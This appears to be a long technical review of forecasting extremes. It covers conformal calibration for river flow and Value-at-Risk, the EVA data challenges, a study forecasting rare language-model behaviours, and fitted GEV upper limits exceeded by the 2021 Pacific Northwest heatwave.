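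Pasche and colleagues tested coverage levels from 80% to 99.99%. Most of the base models' forecasts failed too often when used directly as limits. Standard conformal calibration worked well at the two lowest levels, did worse than the uncalibrated forecasts at the next, moderately high levels, and gave infinite intervals at the two highest.

The extreme version is identical to the standard one below 95% coverage. Above that, it gave finite limits that met the target at every level for all five base models. The profile likelihood calculation failed only once, for the constant forecast at the highest level in one seasonal block.

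The limits were also narrow enough to be informative. In the test year that Pasche and colleagues plot for the neural network, the 99.9% limits were not much higher than the standard conformal ones and were lower in some seasons. The margin was larger in late summer than in winter. On 25 July 1973 the flow exceeded the network's own 99.99% forecast but stayed below the calibrated limit.

These results are good evidence for the method at levels around 99% and 99.9%. They are much weaker evidence at the 99.99% level, where a limit that failed twice as often as intended would still have had a 23% chance of meeting the target. The five base models also share the same 38 years of weather, so their agreement adds less evidence than agreement across five separate rivers would.

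Pasche and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibration sets of 3 to 15 years. The extreme intervals met the target coverage in almost every case, and came closer to it than the alternatives when they fell short. At some of the lower levels, coverage declined as the calibration set grew, probably because the largest flows came in the first, third and fifteenth years, and adding the years with lower flows between them reduced the margin. The default ten-year set includes the first and third years. A forecaster who had started calibration a few years later might have published lower limits, unable to tell from the data that larger flows were missing.

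### What the excluded years imply

The study stops in 1999 because the river data show a major distribution shift after that year. Leaving out the later data makes sense for testing a method that assumes a stable process apart from the seasons. But a forecaster in 1999 would have had to forecast the later years too, and would have kept issuing limits based on a distribution that no longer applied. The good coverage therefore shows how the method performs when that assumption roughly holds, and the study doesn't measure how badly the method fails otherwise.

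Seasonal weights would not have helped, because they treat a day in July 1955 and a day in July 1998 as equally relevant. Weights that favour recent days would adapt, but slowly at these levels, because one year of new data has only about 18 errors above the 95th percentile. The forecaster would also have to notice the change first.

A model that uses rainfall can adjust if storms become more common, as long as each storm produces the same flow as before. If the same rainfall starts to produce a higher flow, neither the model nor weights based on rainfall will correct the error. Pasche and colleagues consider their weighted version suitable for changes in the predictors, but say that changes in how the outcome depends on the predictors might need other solutions.

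### Value-at-Risk under changing markets

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given small probability. A 99% daily VaR is a prediction limit with a 1% miss rate. Under the Basel rules, a bank must hold more capital if its losses exceed its VaR too often in a one-year test.

Schmitt tested conformal calibration on a broad index of US shares, with daily data from 1990 to 2024. The test period was the last 1,751 trading days, from January 2018, which include the 2020 crash. The three base forecasts were the empirical quantile of the past 500 days (historical simulation), a GARCH model with Student t shocks, and gradient boosting. The table shows how often losses exceeded the 99% limit. The target is 1% of days, or about 17.5 days.

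| Calibration | Historical simulation | GARCH | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83% | 1.94% | 4.05% |
| Recent errors, equally weighted | 1.71% | 0.97% | 0.91% |
| Adaptive: raises the limit after a miss | 1.48% | 1.14% | 1.14% |
| More weight on recent errors | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| More weight on recent errors and similar volatility | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.80% |

At a target coverage of 97.5%, the uncalibrated forecasts failed on 3.7% to 6.8% of days. Weighting recent errors more heavily reduced this to between 2.1% and 2.5%.

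Averages can hide failures in a crisis, so Schmitt also looked at the most volatile fifth of days, about 350. With historical simulation, the adaptive method had 8 misses on those days and recency weights had 4. Adding volatility weights removed just one more, leaving 3, against a target of 3.5. Sixteen other US share portfolios showed the same pattern, with average miss rates on volatile days of 1.64%, 1.21% and 0.82%, in the same order. These portfolios were exposed to the same market conditions, so the tests are far from independent. The volatility weights also raised the average limit from 5.5% to 6.3% of the portfolio's value, which means holding more capital.

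A good volatility model made most of this unnecessary. Even without calibration, the GARCH limits failed on only 0.89% of volatile days, averaged over the sixteen portfolios. Schmitt also tested whether past information could predict the failures. With GARCH forecasts and recency weights, 13 of the 16 portfolios passed this test. With historical simulation, at most one passed under any calibration method. Adding a margin corrects how often a limit fails, but it cannot fully make up for a model that ignores volatility.

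None of these limits requires extreme value theory. A finite 99% limit requires at least 99 equally weighted errors and a finite 97.5% limit at least 39, so a trading year of about 252 days is enough for both. With 252 independent errors, the 99% limit uses the second-largest error, and its true miss rate has about a 4% chance of exceeding 2%. Schmitt does not compare the results with a GPD method, so they don't show whether one would give steadier limits at these levels.

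Heavy weighting can still make the limit infinite at a 1% miss rate. This happens when the weights add up to less than 99, and Schmitt then uses the largest error in the window instead. This is practical, but the coverage theorem no longer applies. In one test with historical simulation, faster decay of the weights raised the average limit to 7.4%, and losses exceeded the limit on only 0.29% of days.

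*Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also stays within the range of conformal prediction. The team simulated a portfolio of 20 options on four assets and estimated its VaR at levels from 90% to 99.5%. A random forest alone gave limits that were too low, and conformal calibration raised coverage to the target. Because the data come from a simulator, a bank could use the same method at 99.99% by generating at least 9,999 calibration cases. The guarantee would apply only to the simulated market, and the real market could have a heavier tail.

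### Tail forecasts for interest rates and electricity

Carl and colleagues estimate quantiles beyond the range of conformal prediction in two applications. The first uses 525 monthly values of the US one-month real interest rate. For October 2025, most of the posterior probability for the 99% quantile lay between about 4.2% and 5.6%, but the 95% interval for the 99.9% quantile included rates above 10%. They checked the fit only on the months used to estimate it. No value exceeded the 99.9% quantile, but only about 0.5 were expected to, so this is very weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

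The second application, a more useful test, forecasts Zurich's electricity demand between 10 and 11 a.m. using temperature, holidays and a rolling five-year window. Power companies often plan for demand to exceed capacity on one day in ten years, a miss rate of 1 in 3,650. Each window has 1,776 residuals, so a standard conformal limit would be infinite at that rate, though not at 1 in 365.

Over 2,060 days outside the estimation window, demand exceeded the posterior median of the 1-in-365 level 6 times, compared with 5.6 expected. It exceeded the posterior median of the 1-in-3,650 level twice, compared with 0.56 expected. If that limit were correct, demand would exceed it two or more times in about 11% of such periods, so the excess could be chance. It could also be due to the plug-in problem, because the posterior median of a quantile is not a prediction limit. Demand never exceeded the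 upper end of the 95% interval for the 1-in-3,650 level.

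## Tests in which the true tail could be observed

Real records, such as Zurich's electricity demand, may contain only one or two values as extreme as the forecast limit, if any. With simulated data, the organiser of a test can calculate the true tail or generate enough data to observe it. Two prediction contests at the Extreme Value Analysis (EVA) conference and a study of language models have tested extrapolations in this way.

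### The 2023 contest

*EVA (2023) Conference Data Challenge*, by Rohrbeck, Simpson and Tawn, describes a contest set in an imaginary country where a year has 300 days. Seven teams received 70 years of daily values of an environmental variable (21,000 observations), with eight predictors such as season and wind speed. About 12% of the days had at least one missing value. For each of 100 new combinations of predictors, the teams had to estimate the variable's 0.9999 quantile and give a 50% confidence interval for it. In half of these combinations, one predictor was above its 99th percentile.

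These are confidence intervals for a quantile, not prediction intervals for a future observation, so a good method's intervals should contain the true quantile half the time.

The organisers made the variable follow a GPD exactly above a value of 112, with ξ = −1/π² (about −0.10) and a scale that depended on three of the eight predictors. Below 112 the distribution was more complicated. The main difficulty was working out how the tail varied with conditions. Only about two of the 21,000 observations should exceed their own 0.9999 quantile, and the teams could not know which ones. A standard conformal limit with a miss rate of 0.0001 would be finite even if only half the data were used for calibration, but its guarantee would hold only on average over conditions.

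| Team | Intervals containing the true quantile, out of 100 | Notable feature of the method | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHSmultiscale | 41 | Bootstrap that resamples the observations | 1 |
| Yahabe | 36 | Bayesian posterior | 2 |
| Yalla | 36 | Bootstrap that resamples the observations | 3 |
| Wee Extremes | 64 | Same, with an average of several models | 4 |
| genEVA | 30 | Bootstrap that draws tail values from the fitted model | 5 |
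| Lancopula Utopiversity | 6 | Bootstrap that passes the data through the fitted model | 6 |
| Uniofbathtopia | 3 | Pools days with similar predictors | 7 |

Six of the seven teams had coverage below 50%. Each team computed all 100 of its intervals from one model fitted to one data set, so if the model's estimate of ξ is too low, most of its quantiles will be too low. Even a valid method could therefore score far from 50 in a single contest, whereas with independent intervals it would score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Small differences between teams are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

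### Why most intervals missed too often

Rohrbeck and colleagues attribute the two lowest scores to biased quantile estimates. All seven teams started from a GPD above a threshold, with parameters that could depend on the predictors, yet their results differed enormously. The organisers take this as a sign that results depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

André, Campbell and colleagues (2023) describe the Lancopula Utopiversity entry in *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia*. After the contest they fixed a coding error, which raised their coverage from 6% to 14% but would not have changed their rank. Their estimates were still mostly too high. They kept ξ constant and let the scale depend on season, wind speed and one of the four unnamed predictors. The true scale also depended on a second unnamed predictor, which they left out.

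Their bootstrap could not reveal such mistakes. It used the fitted model to convert each observation into a probability, resampled these probabilities in blocks, and converted them back into observations with the same model. Refitting the model to 200 such data sets shows how much the estimates vary between samples if the fitted model is correct. If the model is wrong, the intervals are centred in the wrong place and may also be too narrow.

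The genEVA team had the most accurate quantile estimates in the contest, but its intervals covered only 30% of the true values. The team used a neural network for extreme quantile regression (Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Extreme Events*). In each bootstrap sample, they replaced the values above the threshold with random draws from the fitted GPD. They suggest that the intervals were too narrow because theySaved computation by starting each refit from the original network's weights, which may have kept the new fits close to the old one. Drawing from a smooth curve may also have reduced the variation between samples. Olivier Pasche, a team member, later led the work on extreme conformal prediction, which sets its margin from errors on cases the model has not seen.

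Rohrbeck and colleagues conclude that an analyst should draw bootstrap values from a fitted model only when that model is very close to the truth. That seems right, but resampling the observations themselves isn't enough either. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (Richards, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Yalla team did so 2,500 times and still had coverage well below 50%. The team's estimates were mostly accurate but missed a few of the largest quantiles. The organisers suspect that the model lacked an important predictor, which resampling the data cannot restore.

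The best evidence about the effect of modelling choices comes from the Yahabe team. After the organisers published the true model, Belzile, Hazra and Yadav tested seven tail models at five thresholds on 10,000 new sets of conditions (*An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes*, 2023). The table shows the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals for three of the models.

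| Tail model | Threshold at 95th percentile | 98th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 14% and 39.5% | 26% and 66% | 7% and 54% |
| Season only (submitted with the 98th percentile) | 17.5% and 50% | 36.5% and 78% | 13.5% and 79.5% |
| All predictors for the scale, season for ξ | 29.5% and 75.5% | 46% and 90.5% | 29.5% and 82.5% |

None of the 35 combinations reached the intended coverage at either level. The submitted model's 95% intervals would have missed the true quantile 22% of the time instead of 5%. Raising its threshold from the 98th to the 99th percentile would have cut the coverage of its 50% intervals by more than half. Belzile and colleagues think in hindsight that their threshold model was too complex and their tail model too simple.

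They had tried to estimate their coverage before submitting:

1. Split the exceedances at random into three parts, and fit the tail model separately to two of them.
2. For each observation in the third part, use one fit to estimate its probability level under its own conditions.
3. Use the other fit to compute a 50% interval for the quantile at that level, and check whether the interval contains the observation.

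One run of this check gave 70% coverage for the submitted model, about twice the true figure. The check measures sampling error but misses much of the error in the model, because both fits use the same form of model. If that form omits wind speed, for example, both fits are wrong in nearly the same way, so the interval from one can easily contain an observation whose probability level came from the other.

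### Scoring intervals without rewarding tricks

A team could have won the coverage contest without knowing anything about the tail, because 50 extremely wide intervals and 50 extremely narrow ones would give a perfect score, as Buriticá and colleagues point out. To discourage this, the organisers also looked at the point estimates and asked for the teams' code. They used interval width only to break ties. Yahabe, Yalla and Wee Extremes were each 14 intervals away from the target of 50, so they were ranked by average interval width.

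The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an interval from l to u with intended coverage 1 − α, it is the width u − l plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value lies outside. Lower scores are better. Each unit of that distance adds 4 to the score for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. An absurdly wide interval scores badly even though it never misses, as does an absurdly narrow one unless it is very close to the truth. The organisers of the 2025 contest used this score.

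### The 200-year level

A second task in 2023 asked for the level that the variable exceeds with probability 1 in 60,000, averaged over all conditions. This is the 200-year level, which the teams had to estimate from 70 years of data. Its true value was 196.6. Errors of up to 1% carried no penalty. Beyond that, the organisers penalised underestimates nine times as heavily per unit as overestimates, because they assumed that designing for too low a level would lead to more environmental damage and large insurance claims.

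The scoring encouraged overestimates, and all seven final estimates were too high. Richards and colleagues estimated 201.25 and Belzile and colleagues 201.84, both within 3% of the true value. André and colleagues' corrected estimate was 213.1, about 8% too high.

Two of these teams published 95% intervals, and neither interval contains the true value. André and colleagues gave 209.3 to 242.1, and Richards and colleagues gave 200.79 to 201.73. The second interval is very narrow for a 200-year level estimated from 70 years of data. Richards and colleagues had trained a neural network on simulated data sets to give the estimate with the lowest expected penalty. Their interval measures how much this deliberately cautious estimate varies when they resample the data, and it does not give a plausible range for the true level.

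The choice of model made a much larger difference than that interval suggests. Belzile and colleagues fitted seven tail models at four thresholds each, and the estimated levels ranged from 181.5 to 239.6. A simple GPD fit without predictors, adjusted for the scoring rule, gave 198, which would have incurred no penalty. Belzile and colleagues had first submitted 189 and ranked poorly at the halfway stage. They guessed from this that the true level was higher, so they favoured models with higher estimates. A flood forecaster gets no such feedback about a level that the river has never reached, so the final results probably overstate the methods' accuracy a little.

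### Rainfall in fifty climate model runs

For 2025 the organisers used output from a climate model, so the tail no longer had to follow a formula they had chosen. Each of 50 runs simulated the same 165 years of daily rainfall at 25 neighbouring sites. The teams received four runs and had to estimate the expected number of times that three events occur:

- rainfall exceeds 1.7 at all 25 sites on the same day
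- rainfall exceeds 5.7 at six or more sites on the same day
- rainfall exceeds 5 at three or more sites on at least two consecutive days

The organisers disguised the rainfall unit and called it the Leadbetter. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), which describes the winning entry, reports that the first two events did not occur in any of the four runs and the third occurred once.

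The organisers took the average count over all 50 runs as the truth. These runs contain 12.5 times as much data as the teams had, but they are still a sample. If an event occurred ten times in them, for example, its measured frequency would have a standard error of about 32%.

Six or more of the 25 sites exceed a rainfall level exactly when the sixth-largest of the 25 values exceeds it, so the forecaster can extrapolate the daily series of sixth-largest values without modelling how rainfall varies across the sites. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) also models ranked values across the sites. It fits each run separately and then combines the runs by simulation.

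Yadav and Hazra (2026), in *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation*, counted how often milder versions of each event occurred at a range of lower thresholds, plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the threshold, and extended a straight line to the target. A straight line on this plot means that the count falls as a power of the threshold, so the tail is heavy (ξ > 0). The fitted slopes imply ξ of about 0.16, 0.18 and 0.19 for the three events. The line fitted the first event very well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a storm that exceeds a high threshold is also counted at every lower one, so the points are far from independent.

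For the intervals, they resampled whole years 500 times and repeated the calculation.

| Event | Estimated count | 95% interval | Rank of estimate | Rank of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 sites above 1.7 | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 3rd | 7th |
| At least six sites above 5.7 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.75 | 6th | 5th |
| At least three sites above 5, two days running | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.57 | 1st | 5th |

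Yadav and Hazra tied for second place overall, but their intervals were not as good as their estimates. For the third event, their estimate ranked first and their interval fifth. Similarly, genEVA had the best quantile estimates in 2023 but only the fifth-best coverage. A single estimate can be close to the truth partly by luck, but a good interval requires a realistic idea of how far off the estimate could have been.

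The ranks do not show whether the intervals missed the truth or were just too wide. For a 95% interval, an extra 0.5 of width is penalized as much as a miss by 0.0125. Yadav and Hazra suspect the intervals were too wide, since their kind of bootstrap tends to give wide intervals when the estimates have a skewed distribution. They also think blocks of a different length might have worked better.

The winning team credits its success to its choice of threshold. It argues that a model with a good fit above a moderate threshold may still give inaccurate frequencies at the target level, so the model should be fitted only to exceedances of a high threshold. One contest is limited evidence for a method of choosing thresholds, but the argument is consistent with the earlier example of the normal distribution, where a curve with a good fit above the 95th percentile becomes increasingly wrong further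 out.

### Rare behaviours of language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before release, but users will send it far more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tries to predict the worst case among those later queries from the test results. A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so each query has some probability p of producing an unwanted response. This probability may be tiny for every test query but substantial for one query in 50,000.

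Their method goes like this:

1. Estimate p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, s = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. To forecast the worst of N queries, extend the line to a share of 1/N and convert the score back to a probability.

The double logarithm spreads out both ends of the range. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes −3.1, 10⁻⁵ becomes −2.4, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Since the score has no upper limit, the forecast probability can approach 1 but never exceed it.

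Fitting a straight line in step 3 means assuming that ξ = 0, because the share of queries above a score then falls exponentially as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the original probability for the worst query. If the worst of 1,000 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the factor is 0.5, the forecast for p is 10⁻³ for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 0.03 for the worst of 100,000. With a factor of 0.6, the forecasts are 0.00025 and 0.007, so a modest error in the slope can change the forecast by a factor of four or more.

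A slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about 32%, even if the tail is exactly exponential. In this example, a slope one standard error too low or too high would put the forecast for 100,000 queries at 0.005 or 0.11.

The assumption can also fail. If no query can raise p above some level below 1, the score has a finite upper limit and the line will eventually forecast too high. If a rare type of query is far more dangerous than the rest and is missing from the test set, the line will forecast too low, and nobody could tell from the ten highest scores.

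Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a log-normal fit. 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

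The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A forecast of the median worst case should be too low half the time, so these were somewhat cautious. But they are point forecasts, and if a developer used them as upper limits, the actual worst case would exceed the limit about a third of the time.

The method also relies on the first premise, that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. This seems especially doubtful here, because some users search for queries that produce unwanted responses and share the ones that work. The published errors therefore come from forecasts made under favourable conditions.

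### Distance, error and width

| Test | Data used | Target | Error of the point forecasts | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, quantile for given conditions | 21,000 observations | 1 in 10,000 | Small for the best team, large for two others | 50% intervals contained 3 to 64 of 100 true values |
| 2023, overall quantile | 21,000 observations | 1 in 60,000 | 2% to 8% too high for three teams | Two 95% intervals, both of which missed |
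| 2025, rainfall events | 4 runs | Average count over 50 runs | Known only as ranks | For one event, 0.03 to 0.98 around an estimate of 0.33 |
| Language model behaviours | 100 to 1,000 queries | Worst of 10,000 to 90,000 | A factor of 50 on average | None |

The language model forecasts extrapolate furthest, to between 10 and 900 times the size of the test set, and they have by far the largest errors. Part of the difference comes from the units, because the 2023 errors are in a level, and a small change in a level can greatly change the probability of exceeding it. In the earlier example with an exponential tail and a 1-in-10,000 level of 22.4, a level set 5% too high would be exceeded only 57% as often as intended.

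The conditional task of 2023 had the shortest extrapolation of the four, with a target that about two of the 21,000 observations should exceed, and its tail followed a GPD exactly. Distance therefore does not explain why its intervals missed too often. They missed mostly because the models got the effect of the predictors wrong or because the bootstrap treated a wrong model as the truth. For a forecaster with many predictors, these errors probably matter at least as much as errors from the GPD approximation.

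Unlike the simulations of extreme conformal prediction, none of the four tests measured how often a new observation exceeds a forecast limit.

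## Heatwaves that exceeded the fitted upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees. The village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, and the heat caused an estimated 619 deaths in British Columbia. The daily maximum temperature, averaged over the area around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, peaked at 39.7 °C. A GEV distribution fitted to the previous 71 years has an upper limit of about 35.5 °C, so it assigns this event a probability of zero.

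In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues calculated the upper limit from the hottest day of each year from 1950 to 2020. They let the GEV's location parameter μ rise in proportion to global mean temperature, so the limit already allows for warming. The GEV fitted the 71 annual maxima very well. The highest was 34.0 °C.

### How the fit produces a highest possible temperature

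When ξ is negative, the GEV has an upper limit at μ − ψ/ξ, where ψ is the scale. If μ = 31 °C and ψ = 1.7 °C, which are plausible values for this region, changing ξ from −0.3 to −0.2 raises the limit from 36.7 °C to 39.5 °C.

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 33.5 °C | 34.6 °C | 35.1 °C | 35.3 °C |
| −0.3 | 33.8 °C | 35.2 °C | 36.3 °C | 36.7 °C |
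| −0.2 | 34.1 °C | 36.1 °C | 38.2 °C | 39.5 °C |
| −0.1 | 34.4 °C | 37.3 °C | 41.2 °C | 48.0 °C |
| 0 | 34.8 °C | 38.8 °C | 46.7 °C | none |

About seven of 71 annual maxima should exceed the 10-year level, and that level varies by only 1.3 °C across the table. It is therefore hard to tell from the data which row is right, even though the upper limit differs greatly between rows. The limit also becomes more sensitive to errors in ξ as ξ approaches zero. An error of 0.01 changes the limit by about 0.2 °C at ξ = −0.3 and by 1.7 °C at ξ = −0.1.

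Philip and colleagues gave the limit a margin of 1.3 °C (two standard errors) on either side, but even the upper end was 2.9 °C below the observed temperature. Symmetric margins are as unreliable here as they are for return levels. The good fit to past data doesn't show that the limit is high enough, because a fitted limit always lies above every observation used to fit it. Only a new observation can show that it is too low.

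Philip and colleagues also tried two other fits. In the first, they still left out the 2021 value but rejected any parameters that made it impossible. This moved ξ from about −0.4 to −0.2, made the fit to the earlier years noticeably worse, and implied that such heat would occur at most once in 10,000 years. In the second, they included the 2021 value. That single observation changed the estimate from impossible under the original fit to a return period of about 1,000 years, with a 95% interval that started at 100 years. They used the 1,000-year figure but called none of the three fits fully satisfying.

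### Other records above the limit

The 2021 heatwave also exceeded limits estimated for individual weather stations. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) estimated limits for 438 stations in the US part of the region, using data up to 2020 and allowing for greenhouse warming. When they fitted each station separately, the 2021 temperature exceeded the limit at 38% of them. Temperatures in the Russian heatwave of 2010 and the French heatwave of 2019 also exceeded limits estimated from earlier data.

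In *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves*, Thompson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) looked for similar cases worldwide. They fitted a GEV to annual maxima from 1959 to 2021 in each of 136 regions, leaving out the hottest year, and compared that year's maximum with the fitted 10,000-year level. The maximum was higher in 41 regions, about 31% of the land area they examined. If the fitted levels had been correct, we would expect this in fewer than one region.

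They then repeated the analysis on two climate models, each run 50 times. When they treated each run as a separate record, 24% to 26% of the records were exceptional in the same sense. So most of the observed 31% may come from fitting a GEV to about 60 years of data with the largest value left out, rather than from anything unusual in the real atmosphere.

When Thompson and colleagues pooled all 50 runs into one fit per region, the share was still 18% to 22%. They conclude that the length of the record isn't the whole explanation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pooled runs contain roughly 3,000 years, and the hottest of 3,000 years has a 26% chance of exceeding the true 10,000-year level. If they applied the same definition to the pooled fits, even a perfect fit would produce a similar share.

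### Short records

One explanation is that the upper limit exists but 71 years of data are too few to estimate it. In that case, the fourth premise, that the interval allows for estimation error, fails, but the other three may hold.

Zeder and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, tested this with climate model runs and artificial data drawn from extreme value distributions. Fits to short records generally underestimated high return levels, which made rare heatwaves look rarer than they were. In the climate model part, they compared fits to 71-year stretches of single runs with a fit to 84 or 90 runs together (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer 2023, *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*). The bias disappeared in larger samples.

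Rapid warming made the bias worse, probably because the fit also has to estimate a trend from a record in which most of the warming is recent. *The challenges of assessing low-likelihood temperature extremes with empirical data* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2022) reports similar results from earlier work by the same team. In the model runs, the next year's temperature exceeded the estimated limit mostly during the warming period, after ξ had been underestimated. Bayesian estimation reduced the risk of such exceedances.

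McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, ran a test closer to the real event. They took 50 climate model runs, totaling 8,550 simulated years, and removed the average warming. They found 351 locations with temperature statistics like those of the Pacific Northwest and at least one extremely hot event. For each location, they fitted a GEV to 71 other years from the same run, usually the years just before the event.

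The fits gave the event zero probability at 64% of the locations, although it had happened in the simulation. Its true probability was roughly 1 in 8,550 per year. At 350 of the 351 locations, the fit passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is insensitive to errors in the tail.

This is good evidence that a fitted upper limit can be exceeded even if the climate has not changed beyond average warming. However, McKinnon and Simpson chose locations where an extreme event had occurred, so the 64% is not a general failure rate.

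### Choosing the case after the record has fallen

People usually question a fitted limit only after a temperature has exceeded it. If the 1,000-year level were correct for all 136 regions, we would still expect about nine exceedances among them over 63 years. Anyone who studied only those nine cases would conclude that the method was unreliable.

If this explanation is right, the first premise is false for the case under study, because a region and year chosen for their extreme heat do not come from the same distribution as an ordinary future year.

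McKinnon and Simpson estimate that the world has had about 156,000 distinct weather events in the past century, counting one per week in each of 30 independent regions. Some of these are bound to be very extreme, and they consider "bad luck" the most likely explanation for the 2021 heatwave. But under their model, the most extreme station temperatures of 2021 had an estimated frequency of about 1 in 100,000 years. With 30 regions and 100 years, the chance of at least one such event is only about 3%. Counting the whole summer, rather than only the weeks around the end of June, would raise that figure, but luck alone is still a somewhat unsatisfying explanation.

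Temperatures can't exceed a true upper limit, so selection can only make errors in estimated limits more visible.

Zeder and colleagues found that estimates were biased whether a record-breaking heatwave was included in the fit or left out. Leaving it out discards the most informative observation about the tail. Including it means that the data end just when an exceptional value arrived, which tends to make such values look too common. Philip and colleagues reduced the selection problem by choosing the exact area for its population and terrain, but they had chosen the general region because of the heat. Thompson and colleagues used regions defined in advance, but they removed each region's hottest year, which introduced another selection effect.

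### Weather that the record did not contain

The heatwave had an unusual combination of causes. A stationary area of high pressure trapped and compressed warm air, as in many heatwaves. But several days earlier, an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air over the Pacific, had heated that air through condensation. Much of Washington and Oregon was also in severe drought, which left less moisture to cool the ground by evaporation.

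Zhang and colleagues describe an argument by Emily Bercos-Hickey and coauthors that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution, because they exceeded the fitted upper limit. When Bercos-Hickey's team added 2021 to the data, the p-values of their goodness-of-fit tests fell from generally above 0.2 to below 0.05 at many stations. This is fairly weak evidence, since adding a value chosen for being far from the rest will worsen almost any fit.

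The first premise fails if the mechanism was new. If an atmospheric river could always have combined with a heatwave in this way, perhaps once in 1,000 years, then every year had the same small chance of it and the first premise holds. The third premise then fails, because the 71 annual maxima come from ordinary heatwaves and a rarer kind produces the tail beyond them. The earlier example of exponential errors whose tail changes at 9.2 has the same structure.

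Annual maxima may not be extreme enough for the GEV to be a good approximation. If weather persists for about a week, each annual maximum comes from only about 13 independent spells in a summer. Longer blocks would help in theory, but Zeder and Fischer (2020) note in *The challenge of estimating high return levels with short records* that a short record limits the block size. Ten-year blocks would leave only seven maxima here.

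The first premise fails if warming has made the mechanism more likely or has started to heat the hottest days faster than the average. Philip and colleagues considered this possible but assumed otherwise. McKinnon and Simpson found no clear evidence in the station data up to 2020 that the hottest days were warming faster than typical ones. However, their climate model projects an increase in the most extreme events during this century, even after they subtract average warming. A change in the tail therefore seems a real possibility for future limits, but there is little evidence that it caused the failure in 2021.

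The second premise could hold under any of these explanations. The temperatures could have come from a distribution that is in a domain of attraction and has a ξ closer to zero than the estimate.

### Pooling neighbouring stations

The single-station fits don't use records from other stations nearby, which can help estimate each station's ξ because nearby stations have similar climates. On this view, the fourth premise failed because the analysts accepted more estimation error than necessary.

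Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2025), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, tested the idea on 7,992 stations around the world, each with at least 50 years of data between 1901 and 2022. Their procedure went like this:

1. Find annual maxima that were far above the station's usual maxima, by at least four times the typical variation. Discard those that look like measurement errors because no neighbouring station or year was unusually hot.
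2. Hold back the remaining 1,541 events, and fit four GEV models to the other data.
3. For each event, calculate the posterior probability that it lies below the model's upper limit in that year. Count it as "very likely" within the limit if the probability is at least 90%.

The table compares their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a similar series of models for the Pacific Northwest.

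| Model | Stations above the estimated limit in 2021 (Zhang) | Events very likely within the limit (Risser) |
|---|---|---|
| Each station alone, with warming | 38% | 16.2% |
| Each station alone, with warming, drought and climate patterns such as El Niño | 28% | 11.8% |
| Same predictors, with parameters that vary smoothly between stations | 10.3% | 93.9% |
| Same, and allowing for stations that share a heatwave | 3.4% | 85.7% |

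Most of the improvement came from sharing parameters between stations, which reduced the number of GEV parameters in the global study from 71,928 to 6,052. Adding predictors without sharing made the global results worse, because it increased the number of parameters fitted to each station's short record.

The pooled models raised some limits and lowered others. At many coastal stations in the Pacific Northwest, the single-station fit had a positive ξ and therefore no upper limit, while the pooled fit gave a finite but very high one. In the global study, some single-station limits were a physically implausible 20 or more scale units above the average annual maximum. The full spatial model mostly gave limits four to five units above that average, rising to seven or eight in some inland areas.

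The simplest single-station model scored best on a standard measure that rewards fit to the estimation data and penalises complexity. The spatial models did better only on the events the team had held back. A forecaster who chose a model by this measure could therefore have picked one whose limits failed badly.

However, the forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because a test of only extreme events favors high limits. A model with no upper limit anywhere would have contained all 1,541 events. It is somewhat reassuring that the pooled limits are plausible in size and that plots show a good fit to the ordinary years, but neither fact shows that the limits are correct.

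Some of the pooled tails for the Pacific Northwest may now be too heavy. Under the conditions of 2021, the full model generally put the chance of reaching that year's temperatures at 5% to 30% per year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the regional average in the fit by Philip and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from stations where the heat was not exceptional.

The global test also differs from real forecasting in two ways. Holding back 1,541 events removed the hottest 1 in 400 observations, including 342 from the summer of 1936, which a forecaster in 2021 would have known about. Removing them makes the limits lower than they would be in practice. But the fits also used data from after each event, which no forecaster would have had.

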